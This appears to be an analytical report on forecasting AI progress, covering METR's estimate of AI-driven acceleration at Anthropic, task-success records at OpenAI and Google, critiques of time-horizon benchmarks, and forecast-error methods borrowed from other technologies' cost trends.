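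The main public support for this conclusion was the 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's index (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and that METR attributed its higher figure to newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of these models finished training between July and October.

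The interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty about method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices of analysis, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Earlier results for Anthropic's models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later gain, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

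Another factor, Naam suggests in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If so, part of its rate resembles MIRI's catch-up progress and couldn't continue once Anthropic was in front. The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. An index weighted towards the work Anthropic specialises in could rise faster even if progress in general did not speed up.

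METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI is less certain than its estimate of the speed-up itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the rate had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

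Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. With β at 0.5 in the formula above, a 12-fold increase in research work would make research 3.5 times as fast. A β of only 0.28 would be enough to double the speed. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that it had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions in its own past research.

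The surveys and interviews are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they don't show how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. Anthropic could measure that by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months. The experiment would still miss benefits that spread between teams, such as better shared software.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning the way Epoch AI checked Hoffmann's. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make checking harder, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would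 help others go faster. The omissions affect this question most, because readers would need to know what drives the speed-up to judge the 80% figure.

An earlier case shows how much can depend on unpublished details. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

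### Spending as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano emphasise a different cause. As Naam summarises their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it is still unclear how much of the gain came from AI.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this. Money also pays for experiments, researchers, data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and any of these could have started growing faster while training compute kept growing at its old rate. In the formula for research speed, if β is 0.5, quadrupling either the amount of research work through AI or the compute for experiments doubles the speed. The models would improve at the same rate in both cases. METR had access to data that might distinguish them, including staff numbers and compute use, but most of it isn't public.

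The two explanations also overlap, because a company that runs more AI agents pays for the computers they run on. An economist can count that money as spending on inputs, and METR can count the agents' work as a contribution from AI. The useful comparison is with what would have happened if Anthropic had spent the same money on people and experiments.

The explanations would give different forecasts if Anthropic's spending levelled off. If spending was the main cause, the rate of improvement should fall back towards its earlier level, but if AI was the main cause, much of the faster pace should remain, because each new model would still speed up research more than the last.

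## Comparing benchmark trends with real work

Like most capability trends, METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace rested largely on benchmark scores. Benchmark tasks have to be cheap to run and easy to mark, which also makes them good training material. As METR explains in its note on the limits of time horizons, developers can use any automatically marked task for reinforcement learning. A rising score may therefore partly reflect that developers have become better at training models for this kind of task.

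Researchers can test whether a trend depends on the benchmark by measuring the same systems on something else, such as the work people give them. If the length of tasks that systems can complete doubles every four months on a benchmark but every eight months on real requests, half of the benchmark growth rate comes from the choice of tasks. Both measurements still come from the same history of AI, so a new training method or a rise in spending could raise both results.

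The two measurements can differ in level, in slope, or in both. Suppose the benchmark horizon starts out k times as long as the horizon on real work. After t months the ratio between them is:

ratio = k × 2^(t/T_b − t/T_r)

T_b is the doubling time of the benchmark horizon, T_r is the doubling time of the real-work horizon, and k is the starting ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-work horizon. If the two doubling times are equal, the ratio stays at k and the real-work horizon trails by a fixed delay of T_b × log₂ k. With a 32-fold gap and a doubling time of four months, the delay is 20 months. If the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months while the benchmark horizon still doubles every four, the gap grows 2.8-fold each year, and no fixed delay can correct the forecast.

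### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing results on nine benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the other three areas, which is close to the delay the formula gives for a 50-fold gap and a four-month doubling time. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled about every 20 months.

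The low level in computer use may be largely due to inaccurate mouse clicks. The creators of OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, traced 75% of failed examples to them. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people took a median of about 112 seconds per OSWorld task and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%.

The agreement in slope is less certain than it looks, because METR often had only a model's overall score on a benchmark. It then assumed that the success curve had a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. If all the tasks took people the same time t, the horizon h would follow from the score s like this:

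log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(s/(1 − s))/β

When the score rises from 20% to 80%, the horizon grows by 4.6 doublings if β is 0.6, but by only 2.3 if β is 1.2. A wrong assumption about β can therefore double or halve the apparent growth rate. For example, the true β for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench is much higher than 0.6, and METR found that the approximate method gave faster growth there than the method that used results for separate difficulty levels.

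METR also warns that researchers may build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave out areas where progress is slow. Many of the same models are tested on several of the benchmarks, so one improvement in training could speed up several trends at once.

For some tasks, a time horizon has little meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes of video, but a video's length is a poor guide to how hard a question about it is. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

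### Task records at OpenAI and Google

In 2025, METR could not tell whether AI performance on benchmarks and on real tasks differed by a constant factor or grew at different rates. Since then, two developers have published results on tasks their own staff gave to AI agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, covers tasks from January to July. Researchers chose the tasks in the course of their work, so no one selected them for being easy to mark. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose over the period, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

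OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could considerably change the level of the success rate. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 57% (40 of the 70 clear cases), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The classifier may also introduce errors, because AI judges tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

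A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The update and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* give these rates for different kinds of work:

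| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Results are also uneven across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

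The figures from the two posts don't form a single series. September's successes included tasks that people had helped with, but November's headline figures don't include them. Naam notes that OpenAI also updated its method between the posts.

The mix of tasks may have changed too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose researchers ask only for monitoring and serving code, with success rates of 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of requests, overall success rises from 36% to 57% without the agents improving at either job.

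OpenAI's usage data make such a shift plausible. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table, had grown notably. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates for reasons other than length. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving October's agents a fixed sample of requests from March.

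Naam points out that Google's figures can't be used to estimate growth because its chart of task success covers only one period. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam compares these records with what benchmarks would predict. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

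Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predictions of about nine and six hours. These predictions are extrapolations from the index, not horizons METR measured. Naam's version of the METR chart shows a four-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

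Human expertise could explain much of the difference in level. METR compares its horizon to the work of a new hire or remote contractor, who knows little about the project. According to Naam, an expert who already knows the code can finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would leave gaps of about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. The correction is smaller if the developers' time estimates also describe a newcomer.

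Impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests have no solution, an agent has to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the impossible requests reduce the 80% horizon by a factor of 5 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5. Together with a tenfold difference in expertise, the fivefold reduction could account for the whole gap at Google. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for impossible requests, and he reports that uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

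Adjusting for ambiguity can also hide a real weakness, since a good researcher can often make progress on a vague question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising ideas based on poor or synthetic data, and both runs left more than half the budget for model use unspent. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the failures suggest that unclear goals are hard for the agents as well as for the people scoring them.

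The way researchers choose tasks for agents could bias Naam's figures in either direction. Researchers may keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agent's horizon look longer. They may also do the easiest short tasks themselves, leaving agents with unusually awkward short tasks, which would make the horizon look shorter.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the more important claim for forecasting, and the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI's own headline figures show how much the growth rate depends on the method. The table below comes from treating the two groups of tasks as typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's logistic curve to the success rates for March and October:

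| Slope of the success curve | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Different in each month | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
| The same in both months | 37 to 150 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes |

If the slope can change, the 50% horizon doubles every 5 months and the 80% horizon doubles only every 19 months. If the slope stays the same, both double about every 3.5 months, as fast as METR's latest trend. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Naam's estimate uses more data than these four success rates because OpenAI's charts include other task lengths, but it is still sensitive to small changes in how often agents fail short tasks.

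Four months is also a short period for this test. If the 80% horizon doubled once in that time, the success rate on tasks that began at 80% would rise only to about 88%. OpenAI plotted September's results for groups with as few as 50 sessions, and a success rate based on 50 sessions has a standard error of nearly 6 points from chance alone. OpenAI also moved research into a more restricted environment in late July, after the Hugging Face attack, and agents may have failed more often there for reasons unrelated to their ability.

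The records therefore support a large difference in level, though probably smaller than 33-fold once expertise is taken into account. They don't yet establish a difference in slope. If the slopes are the same and horizons double every four months, even a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months.

### Objections to METR's measurements

Other critics, including Nathan Witkin and Gary Marcus, argue that METR's benchmark is a poor measure of ability regardless of how it compares with real work. METR answers many of their points in its note on limitations, without naming either of them.

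In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic. The original study acknowledged that computers score all of them, none involve other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. It also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work hard, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. METR accepts that real tasks are often messier and less well defined, and that they require more knowledge of their context. However, the low success rate on messy tasks is little evidence about how fast that rate was rising.

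Witkin's second objection is to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited 140 engineers for its larger task collection, mostly from its employees' professional network. The 97 tasks METR took from this collection had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR paid by the hour, which could reward slow work, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. METR replies that its choices were reasonable and that consistency matters most, but concedes that top engineers would be faster.

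METR also argues that because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, even errors that grow with length would hardly change the long-run slope. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019 but a weaker defence of short trends, such as the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks from the larger collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR's note doesn't address this, but METR later redid the calculation without public tasks, which cut Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours. Leaked solutions would affect the slope only if they helped newer models more than older ones.

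In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus focuses on reliability. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR provides no data for 95% or 99%. METR agrees that a 50% horizon doesn't show which tasks people can safely delegate, because some are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

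Both critics acknowledge that METR's 80% horizons have risen in much the same way as its 50% horizons. But METR calculates the two from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent, and their similar growth can't rule out slower progress in reliability. Naam's result would be an example of such slower progress if it held up over a longer period.

Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software tasks. METR accepts this, and its study of other domains partly answers the objection. He suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than from larger models. METR doesn't discuss this in its note. Tools are part of the systems people use, so their contribution belongs in a capability trend, but the trend could slow if developers ran out of useful tools to add.

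### Finished tasks and finished products

Economic output gives a check that needs no set of test tasks. In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. This doesn't have to mean that the models were worse than benchmarks suggested, because a release also takes design, review and testing. If a share s of the work is coding and AI makes only that part k times faster, output rises by a factor of:

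1/((1 − s) + s/k)

A 180% rise in activity corresponds to k = 2.8. With s = 0.36, output then rises by 30%, matching the study. Even instant coding would raise it by only 56%. Releases could therefore level off while the models' ability kept growing, until people reorganised the other steps or AI sped those up too. Other possible explanations are that some of the extra code is worth little or that each release contains more.

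OpenAI expects similar bottlenecks in research. In its September post, the company says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with growth in measures such as code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time. Agent use is an even poorer measure of progress. Infobae reports that agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold from May to October, but a company can run more agents without getting more useful results.

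Output can also rise for reasons other than better AI. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly. Researchers asked one another for less technical help, which is a more specific sign of useful work. Posts in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels declined, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

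## Forecast errors in other technologies

Backtests of AI trends cover a few years and a handful of models, which is too little to show how wrong such forecasts usually are. Backtests on dozens of other technologies with longer records show how large the errors in trend forecasts tend to be.

Forecasters call such a group of comparable cases a reference class. Forecast errors from the class apply to AI only if AI belongs in it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the costs of all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own rate and noise. Any technology, including one with little data, then counts as a draw from a common population.

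### A random walk with drift

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for the rule that a technology's unit cost, such as dollars per transistor or per watt, falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this rule into a model with measurable errors:

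y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change. The last term, n_t, is a random shock with variance K². Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a new process cuts the cost by an extra 10% this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost. METR's regression line instead treats each AI model's distance from the line as temporary.

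To forecast τ years ahead, a researcher estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it from the latest cost. With μ̂ as the estimated drift, the error is:

error = τ × (μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

The first part comes from getting the drift wrong. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, with variance τK². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

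Var(error) = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

METR's first trend rested on about six years of data. With m = 6 and τ = 3, the bracket is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5, so the standard deviation of the error is 2.1 times the yearly noise, K. Two thirds of the variance comes from future shocks, which more past data would not reduce. The table shows the one-standard-deviation error in this case for five technologies, using the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for each.

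| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Yearly noise (K) | Three-year error in cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 7% | 0.08 | Factor of 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | Factor of 2.2 | 1.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of 5.8 | 2.1 |

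For solar modules, an ordinary forecast error is as large as three years of expected progress, so a three-year pause in the price decline would not be surprising.

The formula needs two corrections. The researcher also has to estimate K from the same few changes, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For m = 6 this raises 4.5 to 7.5. Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to have the same sign. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying a share θ of each year's shock into the next year, which replaces τ + τ²/m with:

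[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Their preferred θ of 0.63 raises 4.5 to 7.0, and both corrections together give 11.6. The 11.6 is only approximate because m is so small.

### Why more models don't improve the drift

The estimated drift is the average of the yearly changes. When these changes are added up, each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

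μ̂ = (y_t − y_(t−m))/m

If the logarithm of a capability measure was 0 in 2019 and 6 in 2025, the estimated drift is 1 a year, whatever happened in between. Seventy models from those six years give the same estimate as seven, with the same uncertainty, because shocks are assumed to last. This is an extreme case of a small effective sample size. Each model's score already includes every earlier shock, so the scores in between show the path but add no information about the average slope.

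The additional models still help to estimate K, and they can average out measurement error, which is large for time horizons. But only a longer history makes the estimate of the drift more certain.

### Thousands of backtests

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These ranged from beer and milk to hard drives. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, used them to forecast the cost in each later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward by one year and repeated this. This produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

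They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise and by the square root of the growth factor in the formula. If the model is right, a one-year error for milk and a 15-year error for transistors should then follow the same distribution, a Student's t (a bell curve with heavier tails). The actual errors roughly followed this distribution and grew with the forecast horizon at about the predicted rate.

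The size of the errors is weaker confirmation. Without the correction for neighbouring years, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. The researchers chose θ = 0.63 to close this gap, although estimates from the individual cost histories averaged only about 0.25. The forecasts also overlap heavily, so the 6,391 errors provide far less evidence than the same number of independent errors would. The researchers allowed for the overlap within each technology by simulating cost histories and repeating the analysis on them.

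Fitting trends to longer windows of data gave smaller forecast errors, up to the 16 years tested in detail. For METR's chart, this would favour the slope since 2019 over a fit to the last two years. However, the backtest from February 2025 favoured the shorter fit, because the long-run slope was too slow.

Later renewable energy costs have also typically stayed within the method's 95% intervals, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026).

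### Wright's law

Moore's law makes progress depend on the date alone. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on experience instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles:

log cost = constant + ω × log(cumulative production)

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, which means that cost falls 23% per doubling.

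Nagy and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison. Lafond and colleagues then compared Wright's and Moore's laws on 51 technologies. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law, and the two sets of forecasts usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

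The two rules agree because production has usually grown exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, Wright's law implies a yearly drift in log cost of ω × r. For solar modules r was 0.318, so Wright's law gives a drift of −0.121, which matches the drift estimated directly from dates. Cumulative production also grows more smoothly than yearly production, because each year adds to a large existing total. If production grows by about 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, growth in the cumulative total has a standard deviation of only about 2 points. Cumulative production therefore rises so steadily over time that cost data can't show whether costs depend on production or on time. The effects of training compute and release date are hard to separate in AI for the same reason.

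Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth in production changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law, because they expect installation to slow down. They also cite a study of the Second World War, when demand for some products rose sharply. The study found that higher demand lowered costs, as Wright's law implies, but that an exponential trend predicted costs about equally well. They consider it an open question which method to use.

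### Costs and capabilities

AI differs from these technologies in what forecasters measure. A kilowatt-hour is the same product today as it was in 1980, but an AI capability trend follows a product that keeps changing. Benchmark scores also can't follow a random walk with steady drift for long, because they can't exceed 100%. Time horizons and Epoch AI's capabilities index have no such ceiling, so they are better candidates for this model.

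AI does have something like a unit cost, the listed price per token for models of equal capability. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gives a main estimate that this price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimate depends on how far apart the capability scale places the models. Removing six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of the three statistical methods it lowered the annual rate of decline by 0.4 to 0.5 in log units, nearly as much as the main estimate of 0.51. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task.

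The price of a fixed level of capability can fall while the price of the best available model rises. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier-level models had grown roughly 3- to 18-fold a year, although prices per token had generally fallen. Capability trends follow frontier models, so a cost history that holds quality fixed leaves out part of what drives those trends.

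Frontier performance may also move less evenly than cost. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 29 performance measures of electronic components, such as the speed of memory chips. They counted an improvement of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and 78% of these advances lasted a single year. Over the three years from the start of an advance, 79% of the gain came in the first year, though this figure is high partly because every three-year window began with a jump. Farmer and Lafond found in simulations that occasional large shocks mostly increase forecast errors at short horizons. One- and two-year forecasts of AI capabilities may therefore miss by more than the cost data suggest.

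### Which technologies get into the sample

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond removed include nuclear power, which became more expensive. They decided which to remove using each technology's full history, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which costs would keep falling. For AI, the relevant comparison is with every technology that was improving when someone made the forecast, including those that later stalled. Leaving those out makes trends look more durable than they are. Even among the technologies that remained, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few histories were long enough to test this.

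A long downward trend can also level off. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found no long-term fall in the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation. They expect the total cost to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecast based only on the total cost would not show this until turbines had become a small part of that total.

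Counting technologies also overstates the number of independent cases. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical histories come from one 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those histories end before the oil price rises of 1973, which made raw materials more expensive for many of these products at once. Farmer and Lafond got similar results from random halves of the sample, but a random half is still mostly chemicals.

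A shared trend can greatly reduce the number of independent histories in a dataset. Baumgärtner and Farmer had data on solar costs, excluding panels, from 42 countries. They calculated that these data were equivalent to only about 5 independent histories, or 15 after subtracting the worldwide average. Shared causes can also make forecasts err in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

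Feedback from AI into its own development would violate the assumption of constant drift. The sample includes some feedback of this kind, since engineers use computers to design chips. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less.

### An error range for AI

Even an imperfect reference class can give a better error range than AI's record alone, because that record is short and contains few examples of trends that slowed or reversed. The usual alternative is expert judgement, which can also be unreliable. Forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

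A rough calculation shows what the comparison adds. METR's original doubling time of 207 days is a growth rate of 1.22 a year in natural logarithms, faster than any cost decline in the sample. Fast-improving technologies are usually noisier, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. At METR's rate, one gives a K of 0.95 and the other 0.59, which is itself a warning about extrapolation. With six years of data, the basic formula gives these standard deviations for a forecast of the time horizon:

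| Forecast | K = 0.59 | K = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 2.8 |
| Three years ahead | Factor of 3.5 | Factor of 7.5 |

The February 2025 forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8 after one year. That error is 2.1 standard deviations at the lower noise level, which is fairly surprising, and 1.3 at the higher one, which is quite ordinary. By itself, it is weak evidence that the underlying pace of AI progress had changed.

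The same reasoning widens the range for the doubling time. Even with the lower noise level, the 95% interval runs from about 150 to 340 days. METR's own interval of 162 to 223 days, from a slightly later version of the data, leaves out shocks to progress itself. Even the wider range is probably too narrow, because it is based on technologies that kept improving and assumes a constant drift.

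## Forecasts recorded before the outcome

A backtest can make a method look better than it is, even when the analyst keeps the later data out of the fit. Someone who backtests time-horizon forecasts from 2023 is using a measure that METR introduced only in 2025, and already knows it is worth forecasting. A forecaster in 2023 might well have picked a benchmark on which the best models soon scored near the maximum. The analyst also knows that exponential curves did well, and may never try the shapes that would have failed. Someone who publishes a forecast before the outcome has neither advantage. Forecasters can still publish many forecasts and later cite only the accurate ones, so a fair record has to include them all.

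Some models can't be backtested. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, models how AI will take over AI research. Kwa would have liked to backtest the model, but AI did little of that research before 2025, so the past contains almost none of the effect it describes. The model can only be tested by recording its forecast and later comparing it with what happened.

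### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast needs a measure, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. "AI will soon write most software" has none of these. "There is a 70% chance that METR's best 80% time horizon will exceed three hours by 31 December 2026" has the first three, but it still needs a rule that covers changes to METR's tasks, like those made in January and November 2026.

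A common way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported results from its 2022 tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) answered 172 questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the experts scored 0.84. Those are terrible scores, but events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries, and the institute singled out this result because it was surprising. The average score over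 all the resolved questions would be a fairer test.

A forecasting record is hard to interpret when the forecasts don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots and poor if they were near-certainties.

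Another problem is that vague rules leave the grade to the grader's judgement. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is a judgement about an unfinished event, although the scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

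Some questions have no objective measure, so the organisers let a panel decide the outcome. Forecasters then predict the panel's opinion, and these forecasts are easy to misreport. For example, experts may expect 40% of a panel to describe progress as rapid but still think there is only a 10% chance that a majority will. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of its expert panel's early results, after an error over a question of this kind.

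### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The same panel gave forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these medians:

| Group | Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year by which an 8-hour horizon is as likely as not |
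|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's original 207. The experts' median forecast was therefore close to the old trend. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the growth the experts expected by December had occurred within three weeks of the survey's opening. The survey stayed open for another three days, so some experts may have known the result when they answered.

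The question resolves at the end of 2026, but the medians already look too low. Faisal reports a work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, Astra's 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. That is two to three times the experts' median for December and close to the level they expected in 2030. However, the estimate comes from METR's new task suite, which the panel had not seen.

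Going from the experts' median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to their median of 8 hours in 2030 would mean one doubling every two and a half to three years, several times slower than METR's long-run trend. Medians from separate questions need not form a consistent path, but many panelists probably expected a sharp slowdown.

Specialists made the same kind of error. Early in 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, recorded forecasts. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

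### The model behind AI 2027

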